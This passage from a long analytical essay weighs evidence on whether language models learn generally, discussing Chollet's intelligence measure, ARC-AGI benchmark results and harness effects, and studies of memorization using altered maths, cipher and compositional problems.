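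Even Molaison could still improve with practice. Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, and over three days he became good at it, though each time he had no memory of having tried before. A language model with a diary can look up every attempt, but its underlying skill stays the same. Without the diary, it can neither recall its attempts nor improve with practice, so it is worse off than he was. With a diary, it can do things that he almost certainly couldn't. GPT-6 Astra, for example, used notes and reminders to run the simulated vending business for a year.

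## Learning to solve unfamiliar problems

Running a vending business for a year takes steadiness and good notes, but models have read a lot about prices, stock and suppliers in training. Critics suspect that models do much worse on problems unlike anything in their training text. If they are right, models are only large collections of narrow skills and lack the competence in new environments that Quattrociocchi and colleagues require.

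### Why strong results don't prove generality

François Chollet, then at Google, gave the most exact version of this objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can make a system better at any task without making it more intelligent, either by writing what they know into the program, as the engineers of the chess computer Deep Blue did, or by supplying an enormous number of examples. He imagines a program that stores situations from a video game along with the right responses, and treats each new situation like the most similar stored one. With enough examples, it would play that game superbly but be unable to play a different one.

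Like Rodney Brooks, Chollet treats skill as much better evidence of other abilities in a person than in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that are also useful for other things, whereas a machine's skill may come from the work of its developers. Even a thousand skills wouldn't show that a system is general, because its developers' work may account for each one separately. Chollet thinks only tasks that neither the system nor its developers knew about in advance can show generality.

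He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, given its prior knowledge and experience:

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ P_C · GD / (P + E) ]

Here ω is the value placed on a task and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it. The sum runs over the courses of practice, C, that bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability, P_C. The other three quantities are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. P is how much of that program the system contained at the start, and E is how much relevant information its practice supplied. GD, the generalization difficulty, is how much of the program remains to be worked out, given the starting system and the simplest rule that fits the practice.

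Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long. Two learners start with 20 of those bits, and practice supplies another 30, so P is 0.2 and GD is 0.5. The quick learner needs to see those 30 bits only once, so its E is 0.3 and its fraction is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The slow learner needs to see them four times, so its E is 1.2 and its fraction is 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36. A system that started with the whole solution would have a GD of 0 and would score 0 on this task, however well it performed.

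Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition of intelligence is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that acquiring skill efficiently covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as a sign of intelligence. Under other definitions, it doesn't matter how a system got its abilities. A system that did most economically valuable work because it had trained separately for each job would still qualify under OpenAI's charter, at least until a job changed.

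### Coloured grids

Along with the definition, Chollet published a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of small coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one task, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. In a single row of five cells, "red, blank, blank, blank, blue" would become "blank, blank, blank, red, blue". The test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the whole result correctly. Every task has its own rule, and the rules use only ideas that Chollet considered close to innate, such as objects, contact, counting and symmetry.

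Henry and colleagues recount the test's history. In 2020 the best of 913 teams in a public contest solved about 20% of the tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. For years, making language models larger did little to raise their scores. The best contest entry reached 53.5% in 2024, and late that year OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, made the breakthrough among language models. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids but requires longer chains of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the original. The best contest entry that year scored 24%, and the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that AI has since passed the human baseline.

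By then the results had become harder to interpret. Models receive the tasks as grids of digits. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses this colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Henry and colleagues take this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. They believe that leading models have in effect practised for both tests, by accident or by design. A developer could, for example, have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times.

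Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC data alone in about four hours on one chip. Cognizant reports that the network solves about 76% of the public evaluation tasks, as many as some language models thousands of times its size. In 2019 Chollet suggested that a system that solved his puzzles as well as people do could take on a wide range of human tasks. He called this speculative, and recalled that the psychologist Allen Newell had hoped in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities. If Cognizant's figure is right, Chollet's caution was justified, because a high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require broad abilities.

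### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or select a cell, though not every game allows all of these. Nothing on the screen explains the rules or the goal. The language model is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not how.

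Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to teach the basic idea, and later ones combine the rules in harder ways. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. The rules of the private games deliberately overlap little with those of the public ones.

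The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people playing the game for the first time. If people need h actions on a level and the agent needs a, the score for that level is:

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

The baseline, h, is the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. Squaring the ratio penalizes trial and error heavily, so an agent that needs ten times the baseline earns 1%. In a 2025 preview contest, the two best entries had played mostly by searching through possible actions for a winning combination. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model may reason for any length of time between moves.

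The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. With made-up numbers for a game of five levels, the calculation looks like this:

| Level (also its weight) | People's actions | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 |
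| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 |

The weighted total is 5.05 out of 15, so the agent scores 34% after finishing four of the five levels. If it had played all four as well as people do, it would have scored 67%. (The formula in Henry and colleagues puts the 1.15 inside the square, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but their text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both set the limit at 1.15.) The agent's overall result is its average score over all games.

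People can solve 100% of the games only in the sense that at least two out of about ten people solved each one on their first attempt, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. In its records for the public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two of 14 solved another. In the forum post *momom2's shortform*, momom2 complains that the designers chose a measure that guarantees high human scores and hides superhuman play. The complaint has some basis, since people who never finished a level don't affect that level's baseline. But a typical player's shortfall is far too small to explain the gap between people and the AI systems of March 2026.

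Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score for the March release, 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives an earlier best of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize first compared the agents with the second-best person on each game, and switching to the median raised the scores slightly.

### What the low scores measured

In July OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history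 exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning from one move to the next and compacted a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize has not confirmed OpenAI's figures, which come from easier games than those on the official leaderboard. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5's score is an official result on private games, so the two aren't comparable.

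So the 7.8% measured how well Sol learns unfamiliar games while losing its train of thought after every move. The comparison with people is unfair to Sol, because people playing the same games remember why they made their last move and the harness prevents Sol from doing so.

The harness doesn't fully explain Sol's low score, though. Even with its reasoning preserved, Sol scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester on the public games. GPT-6 Astra also did far better under the same restrictions, scoring 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web points out that this is the fair comparison, because the widely repeated 99.9% for Astra came from a different harness. Some of Sol's weaknesses must therefore have been in the model itself, perhaps including difficulty writing notes that it could use later.

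In ARC Prize's tests, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off and 17.5% with a low amount of reasoning when the harness kept only the model's own notes. This may be because a model with no hidden reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness preserves, while hidden reasoning is lost. Scores were higher at the larger reasoning settings, so hidden reasoning does help when there is enough of it.

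There was a good reason to use a bare harness. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public games, and it took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Henry and colleagues concluded that such harnesses reflect their designers' intelligence and don't transfer to new games. This objection doesn't apply to a harness that only lets a model remember its own thoughts. Chollet made a similar distinction in his reply to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to all of a company's customers. He admitted that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

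Other firms have claimed near-perfect scores with their own harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games when it could search a log of past moves and write and run programs. Strands Agents also cites a score of 100% for a harness that Nvidia built for the same model. ARC Prize has confirmed neither claim. It doesn't accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress, and has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying people's moves. *Schema* (2026), another paper about a harness, also tests its system on these games. High scores on them could reflect a developer's familiarity with the games, so Strands Agents' result is a reason to test Opus 5 with the same tools on private games, but doesn't prove that the model can learn them.

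### Astra's result

ARC Prize tested Astra on the private games itself, so the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's own reporting. With its reasoning preserved and at the maximum effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer. That is a stronger result than the 99.9% alone, because the baseline comes only from people who finished the level.

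ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems, because even a system that solved a game might need many more moves to explore it. Instead, leading models either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. One entry reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test, where it could run its own programs, Astra began a maze game by writing one to find a route. It then added rules for fighting guards, a model of the moving patrols and a check of its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize treats that performance as the combined work of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such tools.

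This is good evidence against the claim that language models can't learn rules they haven't been told. Henry and colleagues argued in March that a reasoning model works well only where it already has knowledge of the field and can check its answers exactly, while human reasoning isn't bound to knowledge in this way. The evidence also counts against their argument, because the games require almost no specialist knowledge and an agent has to discover the goal before it can check anything.

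However, action counts measure only E in Chollet's formula, the experience a system needs, and not P, what it already knew. If OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, the model would have needed few moves because it had little left to learn. OpenAI staff were studying the public games by July, and outsiders can't see everything that went into Astra's training. The private games were designed to limit this advantage, and knowing the public ones should help mainly with the format. I think Astra probably learned much of what it needed while playing, but a firmer test would use new games of a different kind, written after its training ended.

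### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did that for one kind of skill. ARC Prize gives three reasons for not calling it AGI: the games have a narrow scope and format, their rules are deterministic, and each has a fixed goal that a player either reaches or doesn't. Much real work has none of these features. A manager dealing with a quarrel between two employees has no fixed set of moves, can't count on the same action having the same effect twice, and may have to decide what a good outcome would be.

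In the spring, before any model did well, ARC Prize had written of its human results, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." ARC Prize can consistently treat a gap between humans and models as proof that AGI is absent without treating a closed gap as proof that it has arrived, because a test can be evidence in one direction only. Failing an eyesight test can show that someone shouldn't drive, even though passing it doesn't show that they can. ARC Prize had also held this position from the start, before it saw Astra's results.

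A company that wants to claim AGI on ARC Prize's definition would therefore need tests of many other kinds of skill. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and self-improvement, but it has not released such a test. A contest on the remaining private games is still running, and final results are due on 4 December 2026. Its first milestone prize went to a small open model from Tufa Labs that plays by writing and running Python programs.

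### The cost in energy and data

Even if Astra learns new games in fewer moves than people do, it may use far more of other resources. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, roughly 27 times as much. ARC Prize also estimates that a human brain, running at 20 watts, uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. That electricity would cost about 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game.

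The ratio of $342 to 0.067 cents is about 500,000, but it doesn't compare energy use. A model's price also covers chips, buildings and perhaps profit, and ARC Prize doesn't report how much electricity Astra used. Even if electricity were only a small part of the price, a person's brain would still use far less energy. But Chollet treats energy and computing as optional additions to his measure, because he thinks efficiency in using information is more useful to study. High energy use makes a system expensive to run, but it doesn't show that the system can't learn.

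The objection that language models need too much data bears more directly on learning. The essay *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child could hear at most about 105 million words by the age of four, assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. The true figure is probably ten or a hundred times lower. Language models train on billions of words. The essay concludes that a system this bad at learning lacks something essential to general intelligence, however capable it becomes.

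One reply is that evolution did some of a child's learning in advance. The essay answers that the human genome contains about 700 megabytes of raw information, while the weights of a fairly small language model take up about 12 gigabytes of memory, and that genes don't vary with the language a child will speak. So children probably inherit an ability to learn rather than a store of linguistic facts. This is a reasonable argument that language models learn language much less efficiently than children do, though counting words leaves out what children learn from seeing, touching and being corrected by other people.

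A model whose training was inefficient may still learn efficiently afterwards. Chollet's formula adds prior knowledge and experience together, so a developer can't hide a model's training by calling it prior knowledge. But the formula counts only information relevant to the task. Billions of words about history and cookery count for almost nothing if the task is a game about moving blocks, but for a lot if the task is to speak English. By this measure, the same model could be much worse than a child at learning its first language and better than most adults at learning a new game.

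## Altered versions of familiar problems

People who try one of ARC Prize's games have never seen it before. Most of the tests on which language models do best instead use exam questions, competition problems and programming exercises, which are common on the internet, often with answers. A critic can therefore argue that a model's strongest results shouldn't count towards general intelligence, because the model remembers the answers instead of working them out. On this view, the model is weak everywhere, and its abilities look uneven only because memory hides the weakness in some areas.

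### What counts as memorizing

The simplest worry is contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. This can happen without cheating, because developers collect so much web text that a published test easily ends up in it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) raises this possibility for models that sometimes give the right answer to a maths problem without writing out any reasoning. These models may be calculating internally or may have seen the solution in training.

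*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of American mathematics competition problems, some published for training and some for testing. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in maths, solved 32% of the training problems but only 5% of the test problems. When the researchers changed details of the training problems without changing the method of solution, its score on them fell to 7%. OpenAI's o1-mini solved about 94% of both the training and test problems, and 93% of the altered training problems. Memory therefore explains most of MetaMath's score on the original training problems, but very little of o1-mini's.

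Critics who say that models memorize often mean something looser than remembering answers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses "memorization" only for the near-exact reproduction of text a model has seen, and warns against applying the word to every correct recall. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports a broader criticism, made in many earlier studies, that models have no real mathematical understanding and solve problems by complex pattern matching. Such a model would remember types of problems and the steps that go with them.

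Remembering the answer to one question does not help with the next, but remembering methods is most of what students do when they learn maths. It is a fault only if they use a method where it does not apply.

### Keeping the reasoning and changing the details

Researchers test how much of a score depends on memory by taking a problem that models usually get right, changing the names, the numbers or a rule, and comparing accuracy. The altered problem, called a counterfactual variant, should require the same reasoning as the original. A model that relies on memory should keep giving the old answer instead of working out the new one.

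In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested language models on altered versions of 11 tasks. The simplest was adding two-digit numbers in an unusual base. In base 9, the second column counts nines instead of tens, so 27 + 45 is 73, not 72. The 7 and 5 make twelve, which is one nine and three left over. The procedure is the same as in ordinary addition, except that you carry at nine instead of ten.

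The researchers also wanted to know whether a model had understood the changed rule, so they asked it an easier question that depended on the rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4, the strongest of the four models they tested, had these results when it reasoned step by step:

| Base | Easy check | Sums, no examples | Sums, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
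| 9 | 90% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses, as you'd expect if some of its skill came from having seen particular sums. But memory alone can't explain the last column, because sixteen examples can't supply the answers to 1,000 new sums. GPT-4 must also have had a more general way of adding, which the examples brought out. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can exist side by side.

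Other tasks showed similar drops. GPT-4 correctly predicted what a Python program would do 73.5% of the time, but only 24.8% of the time in an otherwise identical invented language that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In a logic task, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense. The largest drop was in a map task, where GPT-4 placed all the objects correctly 98% of the time on an ordinary map and 9% of the time when the compass directions were reversed.

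In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict likely text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested this with ciphers that move each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13 appears online over 100 times as often as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but from a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

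GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It correctly reversed the order of a list of words 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it wasn't. It could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

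McCoy and colleagues compare this bias to human back pain, which biologists trace partly to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. The comparison is good, and it counts against treating the bias as a disqualifier, because back pain reflects how our bodies evolved but doesn't show that we can't walk.

### School sums and smaller kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known experiment of this kind, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made a set in which each question has an extra clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer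 is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The first two columns are much weaker evidence than the publicity around the paper suggested. A score of 88% on 100 questions is uncertain by about three points either way, so a six-point fall for a small model could be partly chance. Desi Ivanova and her co-authors, who criticized the paper, treat the original 100 questions as a sample too. Mirzadeh and colleagues grant that their results aren't statistically significant under these critics' assumptions.

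*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found that the new versions had a significant effect on only eight. The new questions tended to contain larger numbers, which partly or fully explained the drop in performance in several cases. The remaining failures had various causes, such as poor arithmetic or losing track of which quantity belonged to whom. Only two of the 20 models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

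The drop with irrelevant clauses is large, and larger numbers can't explain it. The models had probably learned a convention from school problems, which seldom contain a number that the pupil doesn't need, so a model trained on thousands of them learns to use every number. The drop isn't evidence that the models remembered answers, since nobody had published an answer of 185 to a question that Mirzadeh and colleagues had just written. But using a remembered method in the wrong place is a real fault, and it would cause errors in work such as accounting, where not every figure should be deducted.

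### What a drop can mean

Suppose a model scores 95% on the original problems and 70% on altered ones, and that a model with nothing but memory would score 5% on the altered ones, because the old answer is occasionally still right. Pure memory is out, since it would give 5%. Let q be the share of problems for which the model recalls an answer, and a its accuracy when it uses a general method on the rest. Then:

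q + (1 − q)·a = 0.95

0.05q + (1 − q)·a = 0.70

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.95q = 0.25, so q is about 26% and a is about 93%. The model recalls about a quarter of the answers and works out the rest with high accuracy.

The same scores could also come from a different mixture, in which the model tries its method on every problem and falls back on memory only when the method fails. The method would then solve about 68% of the problems, and memory would supply the answers to about 84% of the originals on which the method fails. So the two scores don't show whether the general method is excellent or mediocre. In the first mixture, the model might do better on the altered problems if it could be kept from using memory.

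A model with no remembered answers could also get these scores. The altered problems may be harder, and a sound method that solves 95% of easy problems may solve 70% of harder ones. Or the model may misread the instructions, and if it overlooks the change in 28% of the altered problems and solves the old problem instead, it will also score about 70%.

Wrong answers help to separate these explanations. A model that finds the problems too hard will make varied mistakes, while one that has memorized the original will often give the original's answer. A model that overlooked the change will do the same, so it is important to check with an easy question whether the model understood the change. GPT-4 passed this check in base 9 90% of the time. If misreading were its only problem, it should have got about 88% of the sums right, but it got 38.6%.

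Greater difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 has an extra digit, and that a tune in an unfamiliar key may take two steps to recall instead of one. But the reversed map can't be hard in itself, because Google's PaLM-2, a weaker model on most of the tasks, scored 91% on it and 84% on the ordinary one. GPT-4's 9% on the reversed map seems to come from habits it learned in training. PaLM-2 may have learned different habits, perhaps because it had seen more plotting software whose vertical axis runs downwards.

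### Reasoning models

Wu and McCoy tested models that answered at once or after a few lines of working. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy's group repeated its tests on OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length. The new model did substantially better on many of them but was still more accurate on likely text than on unlikely text.

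Huang and colleagues made two altered versions of each of their 279 competition problems, a simple one that the original method still solves and a hard one that it doesn't. Twelve doctoral students wrote the alterations, changing as little of the wording as they could. Each version has a different correct answer from the original problem.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
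| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |

The last three are reasoning models, and simple changes made almost no difference to their scores. They lost about 14 to 16 points on the hard changes, but the researchers designed those changes to require harder maths, so a drop was inevitable.

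Some of the errors did come from a kind of memorization. One original problem seats ten people at a round table, picks three at random, and asks for the probability that they sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The second speaker therefore has to be in the middle, so only 20 of the 720 ways to pick three speakers in order work, and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In about a third of its failures, it treated the condition as requiring only that the three sit together, and gave the original answer of 1/12.

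The researchers read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed eight of them, or 40%, to misapplying a remembered method. The sample is small, so the true share could easily be 20% or 60%. If the 40% figure is right, o1-mini made this kind of error on roughly 8 in 100 hard problems and lost the rest of its points for ordinary reasons, such as missing a case. Outright recitation was rare. A model produced the same text for both problems in a pair only once, and that model was the small Gemma 2 9B.

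Showing a model the original problem with its solution nearly always helped it solve the simple version. With the hard version, it corrected many wrong answers but made almost as many right ones wrong, and most models gained less than five points. Students who have just seen a worked example may well be misled in the same way, though nobody gave these problems to students.

Two papers from September 2026 tested skills other than maths. *Reveree* (2026) gave agents security puzzles that require taking apart a program to find a hidden code. It then retested each agent on renamed and paraphrased versions of puzzles the agent had already solved. On a set called picoCTF, no model's success rate changed by more than five points. The true effect of the rewording is probably even smaller, because agents' results vary from run to run and they would fail a few of these puzzles on a second attempt even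 without any changes.

But the same paper reports that models could recall picoCTF codes from the puzzles' descriptions alone. Rewording a puzzle doesn't change its code, so a model that recognises the puzzle can still answer from memory. A small drop in performance after rewording therefore shows only that the model doesn't depend on the exact words. A tester has to change the answer to find out whether the model remembered it.

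*MemoReason* (2026) tested nine models on documents in which invented names replaced the real ones. When this changed the correct answer, all nine models did significantly worse. When the answer stayed the same, only three did significantly worse, and results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. If the unfamiliar names had only made the documents harder to read, scores should have fallen about equally on both kinds of question. The models seem to have relied on what they already knew about the real people and places, even though they had the documents.

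Changing the numbers in a familiar maths problem barely affects the accuracy of the best reasoning models. But they are still drawn towards the familiar version of a question when the one they are given conflicts with it. This matters when a model works as an agent, because it could miss one unusual clause in an otherwise standard contract.

### Do people drop too?

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a schoolchild who really understood maths wouldn't get such varied results when only the names change, but they didn't test any schoolchildren. Young pupils also use irrelevant numbers. When French researchers around 1980 told primary-school children that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, most calculated an age.

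Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse in unfamiliar conditions if they had to hurry, but could adapt given enough time. That seems right for base-9 arithmetic, which most adults could do slowly with pencil and paper. It remains a guess, because the study compared GPT-4 only with other models, not with people.

The clearest comparison with people comes from puzzles about strings of letters. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what should "i j k l" become? Most people say "i j k m". Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve many analogies like this without being given any examples. *Response* (2023) objected that GPT-3 might be reciting memorized answers, tested GPT-3 and people on less standard versions, and concluded that the claim might not be justified.

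Critics also shuffled the alphabet. If the new alphabet begins q, d, m, t, a, then the letter after "t" is "a", and "d m t" should become "d m a". In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the critics had misunderstood some of the original test materials, and gave evidence that language models could solve the shuffled versions too.

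Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then tested people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on analogy problems that used shuffled alphabets or alphabets of invented symbols. They first checked that the models could identify which letter came before or after another. People's accuracy held up on these variants, while the models' fell sharply. So the models of that time had a weakness that people don't share, at least on this task. But none of these three models reasons at length before answering, and the models that do had the smallest drops on the maths problems.

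A fair test of the newest models would give them and people the same altered problems, with unlimited time and a check that both understand the rules. If both score ten points lower than on the original problems, the variants are harder, but if only the models do, they are relying on familiarity in a way that people aren't.

### Problems nobody had solved

A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 open problems, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget, which limits a developer's ability to succeed through repeated attempts.

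Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. Every mathematician who had tried these problems had failed, so the 66 failures are very weak evidence against Astra. The two successes are strong evidence against the claim that language models only recite, unless both solutions already existed in papers that the people who listed the problems had missed. This can happen with obscure questions, so a careful search is worthwhile before anyone credits the model.

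Astra probably did combine techniques it remembered, as a critic could still object, but mathematicians do that too. The failure in the experiments on altered problems was different: models applied a remembered technique even though it no longer worked. In a proof, that mistake produces a gap, and whoever checks the proof rejects it.

Mathematics differs from most other work because a checker can discard a hundred bad proofs and keep the good one, so a model that reasons well only occasionally can still solve an open problem. Nobody checks most of an accountant's work that way. If she treats an unusual contract as a standard one, the mistake stays in the books. A model's proof of an Erdős problem is therefore no evidence that it would notice an unusual clause if it did her job.

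## Problems built from many simple steps

Some problems are hard only because they have many steps, each of them routine. Researchers call these compositional tasks. For example, anyone who can multiply single digits and carry can work out 347 × 628 with a pencil. Critics say that language models can often do each step but can't put the steps together, and that models therefore have no general method, only remembered pieces of solutions.

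### Multiplication and logic grids

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early case for this weakness in *Faith and Fate*. They tested OpenAI's models on long multiplication, on logic grids (puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house and owns which pet), and on picking numbers from a list to get the highest total without choosing two adjacent numbers. ChatGPT multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on larger ones.

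After extra training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on bigger ones. Training examples that included the intermediate steps didn't change this.

The researchers then broke each calculation into single steps and counted how often each chain of steps had appeared in training. Chains from correctly solved problems had appeared much more often than chains from problems the models got wrong. The models had also learned shortcuts. The last digit of 347 × 628 must be 6, because 7 × 8 is 56, so a model can get that digit right without doing the rest. On problems of one size that was missing from the training set, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working, which suggests the models didn't rely on the working to reach those answers.

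This is good evidence that those models matched fragments, though common fragments may also be easier. Dziri and colleagues also prove that errors add up over many steps, but their proof would apply to people too.

Later work on the same tasks suggests that the failures come more from slips than from a missing method. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) retested the list problem with the procedure written out in the prompt. Accuracy still fell as the lists grew, but along the curve the paper predicts from small random errors. On multiplication, an experimental system built on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of six-digit ones. The model did worse without the system's checks.

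A related failure is the reversal curse, in which a model may learn "A is B" without learning "B is A". If the training text says that Ida Holm designed a lighthouse, training makes the lighthouse more likely after her name, but doesn't make her name more likely after the lighthouse. The gap affects facts stored in the weights, and a model with the sentence in its context window can usually answer questions in both directions. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still cites work on mitigating the curse, including a method that trains models on rearranged text.

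### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, revived the argument, this time about models that reason at length. It used puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules.

The most famous of these problems is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move N discs, the player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and then moves the N − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N discs need 2^N − 1 moves. Ten discs need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767.

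In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding forward or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

| Puzzle | What the researchers increased | Where accuracy had fallen to about zero |
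|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | discs | 8 or 9 discs (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | checkers | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor–agent pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | blocks | about 30 blocks |

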